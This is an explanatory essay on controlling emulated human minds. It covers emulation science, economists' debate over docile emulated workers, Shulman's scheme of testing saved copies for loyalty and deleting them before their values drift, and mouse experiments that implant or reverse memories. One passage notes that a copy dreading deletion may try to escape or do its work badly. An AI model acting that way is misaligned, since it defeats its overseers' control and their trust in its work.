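# Editing an emulated person's memories, motives and loyalties as a means of control

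## What is an emulated person, and what would it mean to edit one?

An emulated person is a human mind that runs as software, built from a detailed scan of one person's brain. Nobody has made one. Researchers call the project whole brain emulation, though the looser, more popular term is "uploading". The literature deals mostly with whether such a copy would work, but a working copy would also raise the question of control, because it would run on somebody's computer. An emulation's controller is whoever can start, stop, copy and alter it. An employer or a state that wants obedience from an ordinary human has to pay, threaten, persuade or lie. A controller could, at least in principle, change the mind instead by removing a memory, weakening a desire or moving a loyalty from one person to another. An edit is a change that the controller writes directly into the emulation's stored state or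 parameters, rather than one that comes about through the emulation's experiences.

### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the standard version of the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop the year before. The procedure has four steps. First, technicians fix a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show the synapses, the contacts between nerve cells. The workshop settled on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, and a scan this detailed destroys the brain. Second, software traces every cell from slice to slice to reconstruct the wiring. Third, modellers turn the anatomy into equations, with parameters for each cell and synapse, such as the threshold at which a cell fires. Fourth, a computer runs the equations, with a simulated body and surroundings to supply sensations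 and carry out movements.

What makes the result an emulation and not merely a simulation is a matter of its insides. Sandberg and Bostrom put it roughly as follows. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would match its original for long. In practice, a model is accurate enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

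*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. This matters for editing because an emulation would hold the person's actual memories and motives somewhere in its state, whereas changing the diary model would change only an imitation of the person.

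All this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail, between atoms and whole brain regions, below which everything can be left out without changing what the brain does. They concede that whole brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. The best known, which the FlyWire consortium published in 2024, is of an adult female fruit fly and contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. According to a Russian overview, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), such a map records which cells touch each other and how many times, but not how strong each contact is or how learning changes it.

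Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used the map to simulate the fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same simple equation (add up the input, leak a little, fire at a threshold) and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does in a real fly. Of 164 predictions that could be tested, 91% agreed with experiment. That is impressive for so crude a model, but the tests covered only feeding and antennal grooming, so they provide little evidence about the rest of a fly's behavior.

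In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, joined this brain model to a virtual fly body, released a video and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more modest result. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model. A program then reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "go forward". Eon's engineers chose this conversion partly by hand. Controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly then move the body. The striking visual activity in the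 video has little influence on the fly's behaviour.

Neuroscientists objected that a lifelike walk is poor evidence about the brain producing it. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to that body in that way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington then demonstrated the problem using the connectome of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons. They trained a small network to link the connectome's outputs to a fly's legs, and the fly walked. In the terms of the definition above, the system produced the right outputs using the wrong rule. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, acknowledged that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". Even Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from within the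 brain emulation community, rejected the claim. By mid-October 2026, Eon had published no peer-reviewed account of the work.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument, but wiring is still informative. In a separate model of the fly's visual system, researchers kept the measured connections fixed and tuned the unknown parameters until the network could detect motion. The network then predicted recordings from real neurons that had not been used in the tuning.

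A newer map, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers the nervous system of a male fly, 166,700 neurons in all. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Hobbyists soon used the map to play video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and judged that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays a rhythm game, for instance, has overlearned one track and makes little use of its eyes.

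Human brains are much further off. The largest human sample imaged at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but MIT's McGovern Institute cites estimates of another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, is more hopeful about the mouse map (five years and $100 million) and expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades".

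Today's models leave out features that matter particularly for editing. Eon lists internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal change as largely missing from its fly. A model without hunger or learning has no appetites to suppress and no acquired memories to remove. Zanichelli and colleagues would not count a model as even a minimal emulation until it had plastic connections and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that shift a whole circuit from one mode of working to another. By that standard, the first model to qualify as an emulation would also be the first to contain anything worth editing.

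### What a controller could do

Sandberg and Bostrom's reasons for taking emulation seriously include back-up copies and the economic effect of brains that can be copied. Both follow from the fact that an emulation's state is a long list of numbers in a computer's memory, which also makes several other operations possible.

| Operation | On an emulation | On a living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Save | Store the complete state at a given moment | No equivalent |
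| Copy | Duplicate the stored state on another machine | No equivalent |
| Branch | Start several copies from one saved state and let them live separately | No equivalent |
| Restore | Restart from a saved state, without anything that happened since | No equivalent |
| Read | Inspect any variable at any time | Partial recordings, at best about a million cortical neurons in a mouse |
| Write | Set any variable to any value | Drugs, electrodes and light-controlled cells, all of them coarse or narrow in reach |

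Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing an emulation of a mouse brain would take 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in total. At the same rate, a human brain of roughly 100 billion neurons would take 1.5 to 3 petabytes, which a data centre could store many times over. A faithful emulation might well need more, since the estimate assumes fairly simple neurons.

A controller can perform the first four operations without any neuroscience, just as someone can copy a file without understanding the document in it. Reading and writing require more understanding. A controller can easily look up the strength of a particular synapse, or double it, but it is hard to know how that number relates to anything the person thinks or wants.

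### The neural code

The neural code is the mapping between brain activity and what it represents. It specifies which pattern of cells and signals amounts to the belief that it is Tuesday, or the wish to go home. John Horgan surveys the proposed codes in Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. The oldest is the rate code, which dates to Edgar Adrian's work in the 1930s. In this code, a stronger stimulus makes a sensory neuron fire faster, up to about 200 times a second. A temporal code also uses the spacing of the signals, so 010101 and 100011, which are identical in a rate code, can carry different messages. Population codes spread a message over the joint activity of many cells. By contrast, recordings from epilepsy patients have shown single neurons responding to pictures of one particular person, such as Bill Clinton. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubts that a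 universal code underlies all of these. Hearing and smell appear to use different codes.

Someone could run a brain without being able to read it, because running it takes only local knowledge. If each simulated cell responds to its neighbours as the real one did, the behaviour of the whole should follow, whether or not anyone can explain it. Similarly, people who write emulators for old games consoles have to reproduce the processor correctly but don't need to understand the games. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore argue that emulation needs some understanding of the system as a whole, but not much.

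To change a mind on purpose takes more. The biologist Steven Rose, whom Horgan quotes, imagines a device that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus come down the street. It still could not reveal what he feels, Rose says, because his response depends on his whole history, including a childhood incident in which a bus nearly ran him over. Rose's point is how hard it is to decode any individual brain. Horgan goes further and concludes that a psyche is not simple enough to be taken out of a brain and moved to another medium. That step looks weak, since a good enough copy would carry the traces of a person's history along with everything else. As a warning to editors the thought experiment is stronger. If each brain builds up its own private code, a controller who had learned to find the fear of buses in one emulation might have to start again with the next. (Whether trial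 and error could replace that knowledge is itself in dispute.)

### Four targets

Suppose a company runs an emulated translator, Ana, who agreed to work for one year and then be left in peace.

The company might remove her memory of the one-year promise. She would still want to stop working, but would no longer know that anyone owed it to her. It might instead edit her desires, so that she remembers the promise but no longer wants to hold anyone to it. A third target is mood and reward, meaning how good or bad things feel to her and which of them feel like success. The company could make every finished page bring a rush of satisfaction, which might lead her to choose to keep working. The last target is loyalty. Ana trusts her sister, takes her side in quarrels and would put up with a good deal for her sake, and the company might try to make her feel the same loyalty to its director.

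These four overlap. Loyalty combines memories of a person, feelings about them and a standing readiness to act on their behalf, which suggests it would be the hardest to write cleanly. Desires may be harder to copy than beliefs. Mandelbaum (2022) points out in *Everything and More* that a belief can plausibly be defined by its role in someone's thinking, but that this is much less plausible for motivation. If so, a copy of the wiring alone might preserve what Ana believes but lose part of what motivates her. Anyone editing her desires would then be working with an incomplete copy of them.

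### Editing and its neighbours

A controller can also get compliance without editing. If the company threatens to delete Ana unless she translates, it changes her options but not what she wants. Persuasion gives her reasons, which she can weigh and reject. Deception gives her false evidence. A controller has unusual power to deceive her because it supplies everything she sees and hears, but she still forms the false belief through her own senses and judgement. The company could also change nobody and instead search the available emulations for one who likes the work, then run that one. An edit bypasses Ana's judgement and may leave nothing in her that resists. Whether that makes it a form of coercion or some other kind of wrong is a question for theories of coercion.

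Some cases are hard to classify. The company could start a thousand branches of Ana, put a different argument to each and keep the one that agrees. This combines persuasion and selection, though from outside the outcome might look much like an edit. Restoring her from a state saved before she heard of the promise is even harder to classify. Nobody has composed a new mind for her, but the restoration has the effect of deleting her memory of the promise, along with everything else she has lived through since. A simulated drug is clearly an edit, because the controller sets the chemistry directly.

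### Would anyone be there?

People disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. According to Mandelbaum, the answer depends on your theory of consciousness, even if you are convinced that the mind is physical. Some theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, or when its content becomes available to the rest of the mind, and software might meet either condition. Others tie consciousness to the biology of the brain, in which case a perfect working copy could have no experience at all. People disagree even about Eon's fly. Andregg said that nobody knows what it experiences and that his company takes the possibility that it experiences something seriously, while Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

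The moral questions about editing depend on whether an emulation could be conscious, since otherwise it is hard to see whom an edit would wrong. The practical questions arise either way, because an Ana with no inner life would translate just as well, and her owners would have the same reasons to want her obedient.

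## Why would a controller edit a person instead of paying, threatening or selecting one?

A controller who wants obedience has little reason to start with editing, the hardest way to get it. The company that runs Ana could instead pay her, threaten her, or shut her down and run another translator who enjoys the work. Editing would have to work better than all of these, and each method has its own drawbacks.

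| Method | What the controller pays for | What the controller has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Wages, for as long as the work lasts | What the worker wants, and how good the work is |
| Threats | Watching and punishing, for as long as the work lasts | What the worker fears, and whether she is holding back |
| Selection | A search for a suitable person | How to recognise such a person |
| Editing | A programme of research | Which change in the stored state will produce the wanted motive |

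For a large workforce of copies, selection is the main alternative to editing. Wages and supervision cost something for every copy, whereas searching for a suitable person or researching how to edit one costs a fixed sum F, however many copies follow. With N copies, that is F/N each, so a controller who plans to run a million copies can afford a very expensive search.

### Docile workers or productive ones?

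Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, two economists at George Mason University, argued about this question in 2016. Hanson had just published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. He expected ems to be copies of a small number of very productive people and to keep most of their human habits, including friendships, love affairs and office politics. In a review, Caplan asked why owners would not instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, people with little private life who would serve an employer without complaint.

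The fuller argument that Caplan set out that July has five premises. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so neither would the law. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. An owner's only selfish reason to treat workers well is ignorance of what they can do. Copying cures that ignorance, because the owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, note what they achieve, and threaten every later copy with pain for doing less. And human control would last, since workers picked for docility would not organise a revolt. Caplan concluded that most emulations would in effect be slaves "with little human personality". (He doubts that they would be conscious, so the prospect does not trouble him.)

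Threats work better when the owner knows how much the workers can produce. Caplan's *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* gives the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile, and then has to kill nine slaves in ten. If the workers are copies with a known record, the owner can set a quota that all of them can meet, and will seldom have to carry out the threat.

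Caplan expects emulated workers to be docile. He wrote that a docile slave is more profitable than a defiant one because the owner doesn't have to spend anything on torturing or scaring him. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, and he thinks emulation would achieve the same result quickly. The breaker is the closest thing to an editor in his argument, because he changes an existing worker's motives. Otherwise, Caplan relies on choosing the right brain to emulate.

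Hanson wrote in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he and Caplan both think competition would favour whichever people, mental tweaks, training and working habits produced the most. But Hanson thinks the best evidence is the most productive people alive today, and none of those he knows is robot-like. He had used dozens of articles on productivity for his book, and had never seen one claim that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argued that threats of pain seem to help only with routine and physical work, and that people who have to be creative, take the initiative or inspire others need different motives. He did not rule out that some emulations would be slaves, but he saw no good reason to expect most of them to be.

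According to Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, masters used close control and pain to make slaves row galleys, dig silver and pick cotton. For complicated work, they gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some of what they earned, and some slaves eventually bought their freedom. Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, but he reports that personality research links docility to neuroticism, agreeableness and low openness, and that only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs.

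Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that free workers would be a better bargain than slaves, whether the slaves rebel or are chosen for docility. An owner should put docility ahead of other qualities only if slaves rebel often and at great cost, which would make slavery expensive. Choosing people without initiative would prevent rebellion, but they would be worse at their jobs. Free workers might also be cheap. In a passage from his book on Econlib, Hanson expects wages to fall almost to subsistence because owners could copy even the most skilled emulations. For an emulation, subsistence means mainly hardware, power and cooling, which a slave would also need, so an owner who refused to pay would save very little.

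Caplan's and Hanson's evidence is weaker than they suggest. Caplan objected that research on motivation covers workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not, worked hard and fast in fear of their lives. The objection is fair, but the example is less convincing, because those scientists also had privileges, patriotic motives and stolen American designs. He also cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* as evidence that people would not sympathise with emulations. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen wrote that some of Hanson's statements about the history of slavery were simply wrong. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, and acknowledged in the comments that the figure was for the whole United States. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, he reconsidered his earlier view that owners had mainly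 used threats of pain to get more work out of people in simple jobs, after reading a collection of slave owners' advice on management.

Threats are also harder to rely on when emulations run much faster than humans. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's five premises, imagined an owner who checks on workers once a day. At such speeds, an ordinary worker would go three or four years of her own time between inspections. Gaps that long undermine the excellent information on which Caplan's threats depend, and they make workers who need no watching more valuable. The owner could appoint fast emulations as overseers, but would then need a reason to trust them.

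Hanson's case against docility does not apply to loyalty. Many of the productive people he has in mind are devoted to a firm, a cause or a group of colleagues, and they work harder for it. Caplan comes close to this point in *Hanson's Predictions*, where he expects emulations to identify mainly with their owners' interests. A controller would presumably want Ana's skill and initiative to serve its director, without the passivity that worries Hanson. An editor might hope to change one quality and leave the others alone, while someone selecting among existing people has to accept the combinations of qualities they already have.

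### Loyalty by saving, testing and starting again

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described a way to get dependable loyalty without altering anybody's mind.

1. Find a person with suitable motives, make the emulation and save its state.
2. Start copies from that state, put them through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch their software as they respond.
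3. If the copies prove loyal, start a fresh one from the same state and give it a short task.
4. Delete it when the task is done, before its experiences can change its values.
5. Start another copy from the saved state for the next task.

A controller could test an emulated person's loyalty by offering copies of the same mind a hundred different temptations, and no copy would remember what happened to the others. An employer interviewing an ordinary applicant sees only how she behaves on one afternoon, when she knows she is being judged. The controller's results would also carry over well to the next copy, which starts from the same saved state. The procedure does nothing to preserve a copy's loyalty, but each copy stops running before it has had much chance to lose it. Shulman imagines billions of such copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, which might enforce a liberal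 constitution or a permanent tyranny.

The procedure could also raise output. If the controller saves Ana when she is rested and interested in her work, every short job can start with her in that state. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, one copy could learn the necessary material, and the controller could then save that copy and divide the remaining work among duplicates of it. But that copy would have had new experiences, so a careful controller would have to test it again.

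Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each will sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Most people would not agree to join one, but he gives two reasons why someone might. Some people think that a sufficiently similar successor is as good as survival. To them, being deleted and replaced by last night's copy might be no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and exactly rebuilt elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. However, the survey question was about successors, not copies who live side by side. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Even a controller without scruples, who could delete an objecting copy at any time, has reason to want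 willing copies, because a copy that dreads deletion has a motive to escape or to do the work badly.

The volunteer must also be loyal to the right party. Copies of Ana might die for one another without being loyal to the company that owns their hardware. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that because scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be murder victims. This gives controllers some reason to protect their reputation, though perhaps not for long. Hanson concedes in his review of slavery that copies of one productive emulation could fill a whole slave sector, so a company would need only one volunteer who wrongly trusted it.

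"Lena", a 2021 short story by the writer qntm, imagines that volunteer. It takes the form of an encyclopaedia article about the earliest runnable scan of a human brain, that of a researcher named Miguel Acevedo. Users copy him in enormous numbers because he wakes up calm and willing to help. He was scanned before people understood what would happen to scans, whereas most later ones wake in terror. The story illustrates how willing candidates might become scarce once people knew how emulations were treated, and how an old saved state might then become more valuable.

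Hanson doubted that shared values would help an organisation as much as Shulman suggests. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that successful organisms and institutions achieve strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. Values are more unified within one brain than across a species, and within a firm than across a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences takes a lot of resources. He also thought that ordinary contracts could secure most of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs.

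This history is stronger evidence against a world-sized superorganism than against a loyal workforce. Unlike the people of a nation, copies that restart every day from one saved state have almost no separate past. Hanson grants that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would find it easier to coordinate on values. A company that wants translators, or a state that wants guards, may need only workers like these.

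His objection about learning is harder to answer. If copies adapt to different tasks, what they have learned may be hard to merge into one mind, and a single version that is good on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. When a reader of Caplan's review asked why anyone would leave an emulation running after it finished a task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Frequent resets would erase that knowledge.

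### Moods and motives by digital drug

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) warns against guessing how emulated workers would feel from their working conditions. Hedonic tone, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant experience is, would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. In the competitive economy he describes, the owners of capital would give workers whichever mood made them most productive. He does not claim to know which mood that would be, but it might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

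In a later chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extends the idea from mood to motives and calls it "emulation modulation". He considers how to give a very capable machine mind acceptable goals. With an emulation, designers could start with a person whose goals were already tolerable and adjust those goals with simulated psychoactive substances. He leaves open whether the method could ever be precise enough.

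Mood is probably easier to change. A drug that made Ana content would weaken one of her reasons for leaving, but it would not make her care about the director or stop her wanting the company to keep its promise. Shulman also foresaw software changes that mimic drugs, surgery and genetic alterations, and expected most of them to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. A high failure rate need not deter a controller who can delete the failures and copy the one success. How far such a search could go is disputed. Hanson expects only limited tweaks, and Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of his book, attributes this view to an assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand.

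The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expected much heavier use of editing, with emulations "lobotomized and drugged" until they thought about nothing but their work. Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that love and friendship help people work together. This is a good argument against crude sedation or permanent stimulants, but it applies less to small changes, which could still be profitable. A commenter on Hanson's post observed that if an emulation did the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an industry.

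### Where selection runs out

For routine work that can be done in short pieces, a controller who can choose among many people has little need to edit any of them. But it can't find a substitute for someone who has knowledge that nobody else has. Suppose only one cryptographer understands a certain system, and she refuses to help break into it. The controller could threaten her, deceive her, or try a different argument on each of a thousand branches, and one of these may well work if all it needs is a password. But if it needs months of her best thinking, it would have trouble telling honest failure from sabotage. An edit that made her want to help would be very valuable, provided it left her expertise intact.

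Long tasks give a controller a similar reason to edit, even when the worker starts out willing. A year of research changes what a person knows and may also change what she thinks of her employer. Restoring her from a copy made at the start of the year would erase her findings along with any doubts, and a copy made at the end would preserve both. The controller would want an edit that kept her loyal while she went on learning, although whether that loyalty would last the year is an alignment problem.

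Finally, a controller may have only one scan. In the early years a successful scan might be very expensive. Selecting a more obliging person would mean paying for another scan, while testing edits on copies of the first would take only computing time. The incentive to edit could therefore be strongest in those early years, when controllers know least about how to do it.

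## What can neuroscience already change in a living brain's memories and motives?

A controller who wanted to edit an emulation could build on existing neuroscience. Researchers have made mice afraid of boxes in which nothing bad ever happened, and have turned frightening memories into attractive ones. In people, drugs and electrodes can strengthen or weaken some desires, occasionally as an unintended effect. A faithful emulation would contain the same circuits, so many of the same interventions should work on it.

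### Tagging a memory

An engram is the set of cells and connections whose lasting changes store a particular memory. Those cells are hard to find among millions of neighbours, so Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT tags them as the memory forms, in four steps.

1. The researchers breed mice with an extra genetic switch, which turns on in any neuron that has recently been very active.
2. They inject a virus into one region of the brain. It carries the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire under blue light, and the gene works only where the switch is on.
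3. They keep an antibiotic, doxycycline, in the animals' food, which disables the switch. They withdraw it before the experience that interests them and restore it afterwards, so only cells active in between acquire the protein.
4. Later, they shine blue light through an optical fibre above the region, and the tagged cells fire again.

The laboratory had already found that using light to reactivate cells tagged during a frightening experience makes a mouse freeze, its usual response to danger, in a place it has no reason to fear. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) then used this method to make mice fear a place where they had never been shocked. They let the mice explore a harmless box, A, and tagged the active cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps to distinguish one place from another. The next day they gave the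 mice foot shocks in a different box, B, while using light to reactivate the cells for A. Back in A, the mice froze much more than before. In a third box they behaved normally.

The first test compared 8 mice with 6 controls that lacked the light-sensitive protein. A second, with 11 mice and control groups of 12 and 9, gave the same result. The fear also affected the animals' choices. When the team used the same method on one of two connected chambers, the mice avoided that chamber and controls did not.

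The false fear was weaker than an ordinary one. It also reduced the mice's genuine fear of B, perhaps because the two places competed for the association with the shock. The procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The groups of cells for two different boxes overlapped by 30% in CA1, but by only about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that CA1 also relies more on the timing of signals, which a flash of light does not reproduce. In an earlier experiment, another group had tagged cells across the forebrain and reactivated them with a drug over a much longer period. Their mice showed the new fear only when features of both places were present together.

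The laboratory's review, *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, compares the result with false recognition in humans, though psychologists can produce false memories in people by suggestion alone. With light, researchers can choose which memory to target, even one the animal can no longer recall. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged the cells for a box that mice had explored at 17 days old, an age whose experiences mice normally forget. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers used light to activate those cells while shocking the animals somewhere else. The mice then froze in the original box.

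### Changing how a memory feels

An editor might prefer to keep a memory and change the feeling attached to it. Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) did this in both directions in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* ("valence" means whether something is good or bad for the animal). Male mice received either four foot shocks or two hours with a female while the researchers tagged active cells in the dentate gyrus or in the basolateral amygdala, a region that links experiences to good or bad outcomes. Two days later, the mice explored a long box in which entering one end triggered the light. Mice with cells tagged during shocks avoided that end, while those with cells tagged during female company sought it out.

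The researchers then shone light on the cells from the shock experience for 12 minutes while each mouse was with two females. Two days later, the light that had repelled the mice attracted them. In the reverse experiment, light on cells tagged in female company became repellent after the researchers paired it with shocks. In the main comparisons, 16 mice went from fear to reward and 17 from reward to fear. Controls that received the same light without females or shocks showed no such reversal.

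The change also carried over to the actual box where the mice had received shocks. When they returned to it for the first time, they froze less than they had on the day of the shocks and sniffed around more than any of the comparison groups.

None of this worked on the amygdala cells, which kept their original effect, so Redondo and colleagues concluded that an individual cell there probably drives either fear or reward and cannot switch between them. The hippocampal cells seem to have no fixed value. After the switch, stimulating them with light activated fewer of the amygdala cells that had been active during the original experience. The feeling apparently depends on the connection between the two regions, which the procedure had redirected.

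Of the animal experiments, this one looks most useful to a controller. A comparable edit might leave Ana, the emulated translator, with every memory of her director but make those memories pleasant. However, there is less evidence about reward memories than the experiment's symmetry suggests. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, notes that the field's main principles come almost exclusively from studies of unpleasant memories. Researchers often study fear because freezing is easy to measure.

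### Switching a memory off and on

In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Nabavi, Fox and colleagues worked on synapses, the connections between neurons, rather than on tagged cells. Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense activity. Long-term depression (LTD) is a lasting decrease, which slow, repetitive activity can cause. Neuroscientists had long suspected that memories consist of such changes but had trouble showing a causal link.

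In 12 rats, the team made a pathway from the hearing regions to the amygdala sensitive to light. They paired flashes on this pathway with foot shocks, using the light in place of a warning tone. Rats that had learned the association stopped pressing a lever for rewards when the light came on. The researchers then gave 900 flashes at one per second, which weakens synapses. A day later, the rats ignored the light. Five bursts of 100 flashes, at 100 per second, brought the fear back. The team then removed and restored the fear a second time in the same rats. In recordings from anaesthetised animals, the slow flashes reduced the pathway's responses to about 82% of their earlier strength and the fast ones raised them to about 118%, so the behaviour may depend on fairly modest changes.

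The researchers also strengthened the pathway in rats that had never received the paired shocks, but this did not make them afraid. The pairing must have changed something else as well, perhaps by strengthening a particular subset of connections that the general bursts did not single out. So a controller who found the right pathway and strengthened all its connections might not create a new memory.

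A missing response also doesn't show that a memory has gone. Rats also lose a fear if the warning signal keeps coming without a shock, which psychologists call extinction. The fast flashes did not restore fears lost this way, so the two kinds of forgetting must differ inside the brain even though they produce the same behaviour. A later study, *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, used the same slow flashes on mice a day after training. The mice showed less fear of the tone for up to 14 days but were just as afraid of the place where the shocks had happened, and their fear of the tone returned after strengthening. The treatment was therefore selective, but the memory could still be recovered. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a review, describes a similar result with drugs, in which researchers caused amnesia in animals by blocking the production of new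 proteins and then reversed it by activating the tagged cells.

### A memory with no experience behind it

In all these experiments, at least half of the memory came from something that really happened to the animal. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, replaced both halves. They started from an ordinary memory, in which mice learn that a shock follows the smell of acetophenone, which resembles cherry blossom. Acetophenone activates a cluster of nerve endings in the olfactory bulb called the M72 glomerulus. To replace the smell, the researchers made the cells that feed this cluster sensitive to light and paired flashes with real shocks ten times. The mice then avoided acetophenone, which they had never smelled before, in a test chamber with a different smell at each end.

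For the second half, the team used the ventral tegmental area, a centre of the brain's reward system. One input to it makes an experience aversive and another makes it rewarding. The researchers stimulated M72 together with one of these inputs, without using any smell, shock or treat. Mice given the aversive input later avoided the real smell, and mice given the rewarding input approached it. The effect was specific to that smell and depended on the two signals being paired in training. Like a natural memory, it also needed the basolateral amygdala.

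*Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food and obesity* reports a similar result with real food. Mice came to prefer the smell of acetophenone after researchers used light to activate a neighbouring group of smell cells while the animals ate a sugar-coated fatty pellet.

Vetere and colleagues could write this memory because they already knew which inputs to stimulate for the smell and for its good or bad associations. A given smell receptor sends its signals to much the same spot in every mouse, and the inputs that make things good or bad are also part of the animal's standard wiring. No comparable wiring exists for the memory of a promise or a sister. In *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* (Scientific American), Robert Martone gives more practical reasons why nobody will use the method on people soon. It requires genetic modification, virus injections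 and several implanted fibres.

### Finer tagging, rules and individuals

The older tagging method is imprecise. Redondo and colleagues withdrew the antibiotic two days before training, so anything that made cells very active in that time could have tagged them. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) describes a much faster method that can tag cells at different moments within one training session. Cells tagged during the shock or while the mouse was freezing could later drive fear, but similar numbers of cells tagged before the shock or while the mouse was moving about could not. An engram therefore contains groups of cells with different functions, and an editor would have to find the right ones.

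*Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions* (Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment for motives. The researchers trained mice to make decisions by different rules in different contexts. When they reactivated the tagged cells for one context, the mice applied that context's rule to whatever they had to decide, rather than simply repeating a movement. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control decisions, shifted to match. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and the mice had learned the rules through ordinary training. Still, the result suggests that an editor might change how someone acts across many situations by changing which situation she thinks she is in. For example, Ana could treat a stranger's request as she would a friend's if the controller could find and activate whatever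 corresponds to being among friends.

Loyalty also requires recognising a particular individual. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026), mice that had lost sleep after meeting another mouse later treated it as a stranger. Shining light on the tagged cells restored the memory. Two days later, with no further treatment, the mice still seemed to recognise the other animal, showing no more interest in it than in a familiar cagemate. The researchers had expected to need a drug as well, but light alone seemed to be enough. The result is modest because the treatment restored recognition without creating a bond.

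### Weakening memories in people

Most attempts to alter a specific human memory rely on reconsolidation. On this theory, recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and the brain has to store it again. A treatment given at that moment might weaken one memory and spare the rest. The idea gained support in 2000, when Karim Nader and colleagues weakened a fear memory in rats by blocking protein production in the amygdala just after the animals recalled it.

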